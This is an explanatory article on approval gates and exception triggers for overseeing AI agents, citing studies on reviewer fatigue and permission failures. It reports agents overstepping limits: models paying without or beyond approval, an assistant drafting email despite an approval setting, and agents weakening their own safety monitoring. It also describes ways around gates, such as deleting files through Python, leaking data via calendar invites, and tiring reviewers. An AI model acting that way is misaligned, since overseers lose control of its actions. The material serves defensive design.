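# Approval gates and exception-triggered human intervention in AI systems

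## Two ways to decide when a person steps in

Approval gates and exception triggers are two ways to decide when a person must step into an AI system's work. The choice matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools or machinery as well as producing text or predictions. An agent can send email, delete files or move money, often faster than anyone can follow. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action in a long chain, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the agent's next action. An approval gate sets these points in advance by listing the actions that need permission, while an exception trigger calls in a person when the agent meets a case unlike those it learned from.

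A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and instructs the bank. Two approval gates require a person to approve any payment above €10,000 and any change to a supplier's bank details. There is also an exception trigger, which makes the agent set aside any invoice unlike those it has handled and call someone in the accounts department.

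### The two definitions

An approval gate is a rule, set in advance, that holds every action of a listed kind until a person permits it. Whether the gate applies depends only on the action, not on how the invoice looks or how confident the agent is. A quarterly rent payment of €14,000 is therefore held every quarter, even if the company has paid it many times before. The person who decides is called the reviewer, and passing the decision to them is called escalation.

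An exception trigger is a condition on the input or the surroundings that is checked while the system runs and calls in a person when it is met. The comparison is with the training distribution, which is the range and relative frequency of the cases the system learned from. An input that this distribution would rarely or never produce is called out-of-distribution (OOD). An invoice worth €600 in a currency the agent has never processed may set off the trigger even though no gate applies to it. A change in the surroundings, such as a bank portal that looks different from the day before, may also set it off.

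Let *a* be the action the agent proposes, *A* the list of actions that need permission, and *u*(*x*) a measure of how unfamiliar the observed situation *x* is. The gate holds the action if *a* is in *A*. The trigger calls a person if *u*(*x*) > *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold. Either condition can hold without the other. The rent meets only the gate's condition, the foreign invoice meets only the trigger's, and an oddly worded letter announcing new bank details meets both. If a supplier bills twice for one delivery, in the usual format and for less than €10,000, the second bill meets neither condition, and the company pays twice unless another check finds the duplicate.

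Calling a person only for exceptions is much older than AI. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to writers on factory management, including Frederick Taylor. In 1911, Taylor advised that managers receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked every departure from past averages, good or bad. Engineers of automated plants adopted the idea in the 1970s, using a computer instead of an assistant.

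Aviation has a similar distinction. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, distinguished management by consent, where the automation cannot act without the pilot's explicit agreement, from management by exception, where it can start actions on its own. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Time pressure, heavy workload and less critical tasks made them more favourable to management by exception. Management by consent works like an approval gate on every action. Management by exception in this sense is looser than an exception trigger because it does not require the automation to detect unusual cases and report them. The pilot may have to notice them instead, and 78.2% of those surveyed said that automation had surprised them at some point.

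### What the designer has to foresee

The contrast is less sharp than the definitions make it look. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a single rule for when an agent should escalate:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent calls a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a confidence threshold (*τ*<sub>conf</sub>), if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds the budget it may spend alone (*B*<sub>auto</sub>). The list and the budget are gates. The confidence condition is a trigger, at least where confidence drops on unfamiliar cases. But someone chose both *τ*<sub>conf</sub> and *B*<sub>auto</sub> beforehand, and software checks all three conditions at run time. For example, it can't compare a payment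 with a €10,000 limit until there is a payment.

Approval gates and exception triggers differ in how much the designer had to foresee, not in whether the decision was made in advance or on the spot. The person who wrote the €10,000 rule had large payments in mind and could say before the agent ran which actions would stop. The person who set the trigger's threshold chose how unusual a situation could be before the trigger fired, without knowing what form it would take. The case for triggers rests on this ability to catch situations the designer did not foresee. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of automation in air traffic control, observed that neither an automated system nor its designer can foresee every possibility in a complex environment, and concluded that operators' experience and judgment would still be needed.

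Some triggers require less foresight than others, however. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. A designer who writes a check for this doesn't need to foresee why a route would be so long, but must have thought to measure route length. The check misses anything odd about the delivery that doesn't affect the route's length. Dekker and Woods had the same worry about air traffic control, where developers proposed to call the controller whenever some measured quantity, such as traffic density, crossed a threshold, because subtler problems might never cross it. A general measure of unfamiliarity requires less foresight, if designers can build one.

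Current writing on agents often treats the two as one. IMDA lists outlier behaviour with irreversible actions and high-stakes decisions as checkpoints for human approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software built around language models, separates approval before execution from "escalation triggers", but counts irreversible operations among the triggers, next to low confidence. The distinction matters a good deal when something goes wrong, although it hardly matters to someone building a product, since both conditions end in a message to a person. If a harmful payment passed a gate because nobody had listed it, the remedy is a longer list. A longer list may not help if the payment passed a trigger because the agent classed the invoice as ordinary; that failure needs a better measure of what is ordinary.

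### Stops, watchers and audits

Both methods are forms of human intervention, which here means that a person approves, refuses, corrects or takes over while the system is at work. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a temporary, unplanned exception to automated operation, after which the automation resumes. For example, a driver whose car is parking itself sees small children coming, pauses the manoeuvre until they have passed, and then lets the car finish. Herrmann distinguishes this from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Adjusting an office coffee machine to make one stronger cup is an intervention, but it is a reconfiguration if the next person's coffee also comes out stronger.

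In Herrmann's examples, the user usually notices the problem and starts the intervention, whereas with a gate or a trigger, the system calls the person in. Approval at a gate is also planned, so strictly speaking it falls outside his definition. His account is still useful here because he holds that people should not have to keep making the same correction, and that frequent, similar interventions are a reason to change the system. For example, if a reviewer approves the same rent every quarter, the invoice agent could be exempted from seeking approval for it, and if a supplier's invoices set off the trigger every month, the agent needs more training on those invoices.

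An emergency stop shuts down the whole process until someone restarts it, whereas a gate or a trigger can hold one payment while the agent goes on with the rest. Herrmann points out that people avoid costly stops and let a doubtful process run on. He also describes truck drivers who switch off a brake assistant because it brakes needlessly when cars merge in front of them, and who sometimes forget to switch it back on.

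Under continuous monitoring, a person watches the process and decides when to step in. A person who approves the system's output is usually called "in the loop", and one who monitors it and can intervene is "on the loop". *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar, uses the terms this way. A gate puts the reviewer in the loop for the listed actions only. Neither term fits an exception trigger well, because the person may be doing something else until the system calls. The seminar discussed the example of a remote supervisor who is responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles but doesn't watch any of them. The vehicles escalate critical situations but make the time-critical decisions themselves, and every call forces the supervisor to drop another task.

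People also drift from one arrangement to another as they get used to an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on Anthropic's study of how people use its programming agent. Experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, for over forty minutes in the longest sessions, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. They had moved from in the loop to on the loop, and were watching for the kinds of problems that an exception trigger detects automatically.

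Review can also happen after the fact. An auditor who goes through the month's payments may find the double billing, and the company may get its money back. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the harm can be undone. Banks, for example, sometimes discover fraud in time to reverse the transaction (Manheim and Homewood, 2025, *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*).

Manheim and Homewood build a wider distinction on this. They define control as operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight covers review afterwards, along with policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. (Langer and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly, for monitoring and intervening while the system runs.) Under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, an approval gate is a control. Alerts about anomalies, which closely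 resemble exception triggers, are a form of oversight that prevents harm only when a control is attached. This distinction helps identify a real design error. If the invoice agent emails the accounts department about a strange invoice but pays it in the meantime, the alert doesn't prevent the payment. To prevent harm, the trigger needs a fallback state, which is what the system does until a person answers, such as stopping, waiting or pulling over.

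The default matters for gates too. Dekker and Woods reproduce a ten-step scale of supervisory control from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. On that scale, a machine that acts only if its supervisor approves is one step away from a machine that acts unless the supervisor objects within a set time. If a busy reviewer never opens the message, a gate blocks the payment, while a veto period releases it as if the reviewer had approved.

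### What must hold for each method to prevent harm

The argument for an approval gate has four premises:

1. Every action that matters is on the list, and the software recognises it when the agent proposes it.
2. A listed action cannot run without a decision.
3. The reviewer notices what is wrong with the request.
4. The harm prevented is worth the delay.

The argument for an exception trigger also has four:

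1. The system recognises that the case is unfamiliar.
2. It asks when asking is worthwhile.
3. It can wait safely.
4. A person is available, and answers better than the system would have.

None of these conditions is safe to assume, and the following sections test each in turn. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025) is a law firm's summary of *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions. Its list of myths includes the claim that these systems always stay within set boundaries, which bears on the gate's second premise. The list also includes the trigger's first premise, that the systems reliably hand over to people in unusual situations. The EDPS rejects this premise outright because most systems cannot judge their own limits accurately.

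The gate stops a harmful action only if its first three premises all hold. In an invented example, the list and its recognition cover 95% of harmful actions, 99% of those are really held, and the reviewer spots the problem in 70% of the requests that arrive. The gate then stops 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 66%, of harmful actions, and perfect enforcement would add less than one percentage point. A longer list strengthens the first premise but also sends the reviewer more requests, which can weaken the third through approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. The list can also have gaps. For example, a rule that requires approval for payments above €10,000 misses a €15,000 bill paid in two halves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can take, from operator to observer, and leaves open the question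 of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

The user's fourth role is approver, in which the agent contacts them when it reaches a consequential action or gets stuck, for instance because it lacks a password. Getting stuck is the easy case for a trigger, because the agent cannot continue anyway. The trigger's first premise concerns the harder case, in which an agent misreads a strange invoice and continues without getting stuck.

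Even perfect recognition of the unfamiliar would not settle the second premise, because unfamiliarity and danger are different properties. Stopping for a supplier's harmless new letterhead is a false alarm, and letting through a competent forgery of a familiar invoice is a miss. Dekker and Woods make a related distinction between an anomaly, a departure from what one expects of the process, and an exception, a judgment that whoever is handling the anomaly is not coping. The trigger measures something closer to an anomaly, but the company wants to know whether the agent will get this invoice wrong.

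An invoice due in thirty days can wait for a person to review it, but a car at speed leaves no time for that. Dekker and Woods also found that the right moment to step in may be hard to identify. They gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher a simulated incident in which an aircraft lost its radio in airspace where crews chose their own routes. Intervening early seemed hard to justify and would have meant taking over many aircraft at once, but by the time the evidence was clear, there would be little room to act. The group couldn't agree on a course and left the problem to the pilots. This was one small group working from static radar pictures with no hard time limit, so the result is weak evidence of how often such deadlocks happen. The dilemma exists however common they are, because calling a person early means acting on thin evidence, and calling later means handing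 over a situation that is already going wrong.

The last premise compares the person's answer with the system's. Langer and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective only with access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and fitting intentions. A clerk who sees only "unusual invoice, approve?" lacks the facts. Feng and colleagues add that involving a user can introduce errors the agent would have avoided when the material is too complex for the user to follow. If nobody can be reached, IMDA advises denying the action by default, which for an invoice costs little more than a late fee.

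## Approval gates: listing the actions that need permission

An approval gate can fail before any reviewer sees a request. The list of actions that need permission may omit a harmful action, or a listed action may run without permission. Both failures come from the software and the wording of the list, so a company can check for them before deploying an agent.

Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier €12,400. A working gate takes the payment through six steps:

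1. The agent proposes the payment as a structured request that names the payee, the account, the amount and the invoice.
2. Software outside the model compares the request with the list and finds an amount above €10,000.
3. The software pauses the run and saves its state.
4. The reviewer sees the proposed payment and the invoice behind it.
5. The reviewer approves the payment, refuses it or edits it, for example by correcting the amount.
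6. The software sends the approved version to the bank, or cancels it if the approval has expired.

Saving the state matters because people may take days to answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, uses an expense claim as an example. The code checks that the amount is positive, reports that it is waiting, and pauses for up to seven days, during which the agent doesn't need to keep running. The guide also shows how to remind the reviewer after four hours and pass the request to a manager after twenty-four. Developers can set the software to reject or escalate the claim if time runs out.

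### Why the rule must sit outside the model

Telling an agent which actions need approval and relying on it to wait is simpler, but agents don't always wait. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models in simulated banks, where they were required to get approval through a review queue before certain payments but could pay without it. On nine tasks, the models took the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16%). In 31 of the 41 they had no approval, in five they paid more than the approved amount, and in five they paid $20.47 less. In one attempt, a model read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when it had authority for only $43,650. Grok 4.7 didn't break the rule in any of its 67 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon broke it in 17 of 64. Even 67 attempts without a violation can't rule out a failure rate of a few percent,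 which is a lot for a company that makes thousands of payments.

Instructions can also get lost. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, and found 56 in which the model hadn't followed explicit instructions. In 28 of the reports, the software had shortened a long session and dropped the instruction from the text the model works from. A model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't prevent those failures, because the instruction is no longer in its input.

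A rule outside the model still has to control the action. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a gate works only if the reviewer's decision reaches a point in the software where a refusal changes what can happen next. The book-length guide recommends tracing a proposed action from approval to lasting change, an audit that its author's own approval queue failed.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) gives the condition formally. In simplified notation:

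$$\text{Permit} = [\delta = \text{act}] \;\land \bigwedge_{g \in G} [g = 1]$$

Here *δ* is the step that the system's policy selects, and *G* is the set of gates that apply to it. The action runs only if the policy selects "act" and every gate returns 1, so a gate that returns 0 or nothing blocks it. The alternative is to add up weighted risk signals and allow any action that scores below a limit. If a missing approval adds 0.3 to a payment's risk score and the limit is 0.5, a small payment to a familiar supplier could still go through without approval.

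The same condition rules out treating silence as approval. If waiting would cause harm, as with an unpaid electricity bill, the software should find another reviewer before the deadline, like the software in Cloudflare's example.

Users can't always tell whether a gate is working. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With its "Needs approval" setting on, Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. These products change quickly, so the details may be out of date. A company should test such a setting with a harmless action before relying on it.

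### Tying the approval to the transaction

The software must carry out only the transaction that the reviewer approved. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, which accompanies the EU's payment services directive, already sets this rule for payments. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for those details. Changing either one makes the code invalid.

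An agent may keep working after it asks for permission, so the action it plans to take can change after someone approves it. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that raises the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky would cancel the approval at that point and ask again, and would also set a time limit, such as five minutes. The approval screen should show the recipient, the exact change, the money and records affected, and the consequences, not just "Continue with agent action."

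An approval can also become outdated if circumstances change while the request stays the same. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that marks an invoice as paid. The company might blocklist the supplier after the approval. The researchers' software, EffectMatch, therefore makes each approval valid for a single use, until a set time, and only while the records remain unchanged.

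Single-use approvals protect against duplicate payments. If the bank's reply to a payment gets lost, a naive program tries again and pays twice. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends anything, so a second attempt has no valid approval, even after a crash. As a result, a payment that never reached the bank also needs a new decision.

An approved action can have side effects too. In the example, the reviewer approves one change, *A*, but the database has a rule of its own that also creates a notification, so the actual outcome is *E*:

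$$A = \{\text{invoice 4711: pending} \to \text{paid}\}, \qquad E = A \uplus \{\text{insert notification 4711}\}$$

The symbol ⊎ means that the notification comes on top of the approved change. EffectMatch makes the changes provisionally, compares *E* with *A*, and undoes both changes if they differ. It also doesn't count the result as a success if it can't establish the whole of *E*. On twelve business tasks, it let every correct run through and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each of which the researchers tried three times. They introduced the faults themselves, on systems they had configured for the test, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often companies need it. EffectMatch can't take back a payment that has already left the bank and can only stop the work that depends on it.

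### Drawing the classes

Nobody can list every action, so designers list classes of actions instead. They can define a class by the tool the agent uses, by the amount, by whether the company can undo the action, or by whether it affects outsiders. For the invoice agent, each of these definitions includes some harmless actions and misses some harmful ones.

| Class drawn by | Rule | Harmless action it holds | Harmful action it misses |
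|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Every use of the bank's payment tool | A €9 parking fee | A standing order set up through the account settings |
| Amount | Payments above €10,000 | The quarterly rent | Forty payments of €900 to a fraudster |
| Reversibility | Anything the company cannot undo | A routine transfer to an old supplier | A reversible edit to a supplier's record that nobody notices |
| Effect on outsiders | Anything that sends money or information out | A receipt for a supplier | The deletion of the company's own accounts |

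Listing actions by tool name makes them easiest to match, but it also makes the approval requirement easiest to get around. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that requires approval for external email. Instead of sending an email, the agent schedules a meeting with an outsider and sends the same information in the calendar invitation. The proposed remedy is to require approval for any action that can transmit information externally, whichever tool the agent uses.

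Someone then has to decide which tools can do that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, using their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model agreed with human labellers on the main action for 90% and on the full set of actions for 69%. Yan then simulated a ban on each class of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary stops to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model was confident in its wrong answers. Yan concludes that such sorting is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

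The €10,000 limit catches many routine payments and misses some that need review. Suppose 60 payments a month exceed it, and 55 of them are rent, wages and energy bills. The reviewer then reads eleven routine requests for every one that needs thought. The forty payments of €900 add up to €36,000 but never reach the gate. Lowering the limit to €500 would catch them, along with most of the company's ordinary bills. A better rule is to hold any payment that would bring the supplier's total for the past 30 days above €10,000. This would stop the twelfth €900 payment, after €9,900 had been paid, though a fraudster using several supplier names would get more.

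Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, studied the general form of this problem, in which each action passes its own check but the actions together break the overall policy. They ran an agent 60 times on a task where individually acceptable disclosures could together exceed what the user had consented to, and it broke the policy in 22 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that accounted for how the actions combined eliminated the failures.

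Even a guard with the full history of a run misses some violations. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, an assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers different free slots depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. A well-behaved assistant could have made either offer, so a guard that sees one run at a time can't flag either without also raising false alarms. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs. Nine language models approved nearly all the actions when they checked them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

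The hardest gap to close in an approval list is the action nobody thought of. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, which is a reason to require approval for changes to monitoring, permissions and the approval list itself. A designer can also list the safe actions instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person. Forgetting an entry then usually causes a delay rather than harm. But the reviewer gets more requests, and people under pressure to reduce them may add actions to the safe list too freely.

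### What a command's name hides

Lists are especially weak for agents that write and run computer commands, because it is hard to tell from a command's name what it will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code is in the file. An agent whose delete command is blocked can delete the same file with a line of Python. Some programming agents come with more than a hundred rules for matching commands. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which such filters failed because they checked the text of a command rather than its effect. In 77 reports, the agent could bypass the rules more simply, because they covered its built-in file tools but not the general command line.

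Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agent products. Most came from the bug trackers of software projects on GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Confirmed harm accounts for 158 of them, demonstrated attacks for 49, and weaknesses without a demonstrated effect for 83. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work. A report could have several causes:

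| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The software around the model, including its filters and fixed policies | 218 |
| The model, through wrong actions or unfollowed instructions | 168 |
| User review | 105 |

The study links 105 reports to user review, but in 80 of them the action ran under automatic approval and nobody reviewed it, typically because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. These figures can't show how often gates fail, because people post about failures and not about prompts that worked. They do show that the software and the user can both contribute to a gate's failure in the same incident.

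Zhong and colleagues' remedy is to enforce the rule where the effect happens. Their file system, YoloFS, asks for permission when any command tries to reach a protected file, whatever the command's name. It also keeps changes provisional until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. This works because software can hold back a change to a file. But nothing can undo an agent's reading of a password, so such reads still need an approval gate beforehand.

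### One action, a session, for good, or a whole plan

Asking permission for each action is safest but produces the most requests, so most products offer broader permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 59 papers, 21 agent systems in commercial or public use, and 26 security plugins. Of the 21 systems, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users limit which resources, such as folders, it can reach, and 14 let users write policies. None uses the two approaches that appeared in 13 of the papers: labelling data by how far to trust it, and automatically checking each action against the user's original request.

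Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that human decisions are more reliable than automated ones. The evidence is weak, because companies may choose approval prompts that are easy to build or that shift responsibility to the user. Many written policies are plain-language notes that the agent itself interprets, so they aren't always human decisions in practice, and the problem of a rule inside the model returns. Having a model write formal rules doesn't solve this problem either. In one system Wang and colleagues cite, the generated rules covered 71% of what was needed.

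Broader permission often covers more than the user had in mind. In Zhong and colleagues' example, OpenAI's programming agent Codex asks to replace one word in one file and offers not to ask again for that editing command. A user who accepts the offer has reviewed one small change but exempted a command that can also rewrite other files. Granting permission for a single session limits this risk only if the session really ends. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started without old permissions, but reopened sessions kept theirs. They found no way to revoke folder access within the app. Of the 21 research proposals they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

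A standing permission suits the rent payment because the company can limit it to a known landlord, account, amount and date. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises developers to tie each standing permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and to exclude high-risk operations. AWS notes that people then make the judgment when they grant the permission, rather than before each action. If the landlord's account later changes, the payment should no longer match the permission, and it goes back to the reviewer.

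A reviewer can also approve a whole plan, such as Friday's 38 payments. The EU payment rules allow this for batches, with a code tied to the total and the named payees, but an agent needs a stricter check. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, all 32 attempts distributed exactly $40,000 among the right partners, but 15 divided it wrongly, and one partner received $165 too much. An approval tied only to the total and the names would have allowed all 15. The approved plan has to specify each amount, and any payment the agent adds needs a new decision.

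### When users write the list

In August 2026, Yan tested whether people do better if they set the rules themselves. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were needed for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. Thirty-four participants decided on every action. Another 44 decided only on the actions that a model passed to them, which included all seven that went beyond the tasks. The remaining 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

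People who wrote rules blocked about 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those asked to approve every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. After adjustment, the rule writers' rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their 14.5-point gap with the model-assisted group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced approval requests from 18 to 10.9 per person but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

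The rules explain much of this. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unwanted action and no necessary one, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and "ask" was a reasonable choice.

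Late in the study, Yan added people to the rule-writing group without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded. The day was simulated, nobody stood to lose money, and the study included only four classes. The experiment also can't show why people who had chosen "ask" went on to approve more. Its clearest lesson is that an "ask" entry on a list only postpones the decision, so a company that already knows the answer should write "never" or "allow".

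### Learning the list from examples

Researchers have also tried to make software learn the list from people's decisions. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did this for agents that learned Atari games by trial and error. They counted one kind of event in each game as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. A second program, the blocker, learned from these decisions and then took over from the person.

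The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where any death on the first level counted as a catastrophe, it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The game rewards a well-timed death with a chance to repeat an easy level, and an earlier version of the blocker failed badly when, after 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the blocker didn't detect the danger.

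The researchers also worked out the cost in human time:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours, but this was while the agent still attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, *ρ* rose to about 100,000, and the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which the agent can walk off ledges, the estimate was at least a year. The method therefore takes the most human time when the agent is already fairly safe, because catastrophes are rarer.

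Office agents avoid part of this problem because software can pause a payment and people don't have to watch every frame. Later systems also need fewer examples. Among the proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, one predicts permissions from a limited set of the user's past decisions, and five others predict them from context, such as the user's request. Some commercial agents now use a language model as an automated reviewer. The Road Runner failure still applies to learned lists. A fraudster can keep sending different invoices until one gets through, even though an invoice agent that has finished training doesn't search for gaps in the blocker itself.

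## Whether reviewers notice a dangerous request

Once a gate has paused a dangerous action, the outcome depends on whether the reviewer notices the danger. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company's programming agent would stop asking most users to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command was only displayed, so approving it did no damage.

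Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The article doesn't report how many testers saw the command at each point or whether the timing was random, so part of the drop may be because the testers still answering prompts that late differed from the rest.

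If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of dangerous requests, the gate in the first section's invented example would stop about 13% of harmful actions instead of 66%.

Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks.

### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic sells the product whose new default the experiment supports. In the same test, its automated reviewer reportedly blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, a result that looked better the worse people did. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) nevertheless accepted the human result because he already believed confirmation fatigue was real. He wanted independent confirmation of a different claim, that the automated reviewer resists hidden instructions.

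Researchers with no such product to sell have also found that people approve many requests they should refuse. In Yan's simulated day, people who decided on every action approved 40% of the unwanted ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that volunteers with an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Both rates are far below the 86% in Anthropic's test. The general finding therefore holds despite the conflict of interest, but the 13.6% figure comes from one company's experiment.

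The testers also worked on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have been less alarmed by a command to delete a database than its owner would be. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which would make the result too favourable. The testers' expertise is also uncertain, because the article calls them professional testers while a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. A tester who couldn't understand the command might approve it even after reading it carefully.

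This objection weakens the 13.6% figure more than the decline in refusals. The stakes were as low at the fifth prompt as at the sixtieth, so they can't easily explain why refusals fell. Harm also gets past approval outside the laboratory. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. How often this happens across all sessions can't be estimated from flagged sessions alone.

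The third objection concerns the 97%. If nearly all requests are safe, a good reviewer should approve nearly all of them. Let *π* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of harmless ones refused for other reasons:

$$P(\text{approve}) = 1 - [\pi h + (1-\pi) f]$$

Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous and a reviewer refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would approve 97.0% of all requests if they missed every dangerous one, and 96.9% if they caught every one. These rates are too close to show whether the reviewer notices danger, so the objection to the 97% figure is valid. It doesn't apply to the experiment, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

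The 39% for plans shows that the same users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the figure doesn't separate those rejections from the ones that prevented harm.

### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. At the measured rate of 13.6%, the reviewer stops an average of 1.36 dangerous requests and lets the rest through. The chance that all ten get through is 0.864¹⁰, or about 23%. At the 5% rate measured late in sessions, the reviewer stops an average of 0.5, and the chance that all ten get through rises to about 60%.

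If the reviewer also refuses 3% of all requests, as Anthropic's users do, only one or two of about 300 refusals stop something dangerous. To a manager who counted refusals, the reviewer would look busy and critical.

Nobody knows how common dangerous requests are, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough indication. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, a model judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Not all of these are dangerous, since most emails to customers are harmless.

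An attacker can choose when to send a dangerous request, whereas the example assumes such requests arrive at random. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker who can make an agent send fifty trivial requests before the harmful one faces a reviewer who may refuse only 5% of the time.

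### Why people miss them

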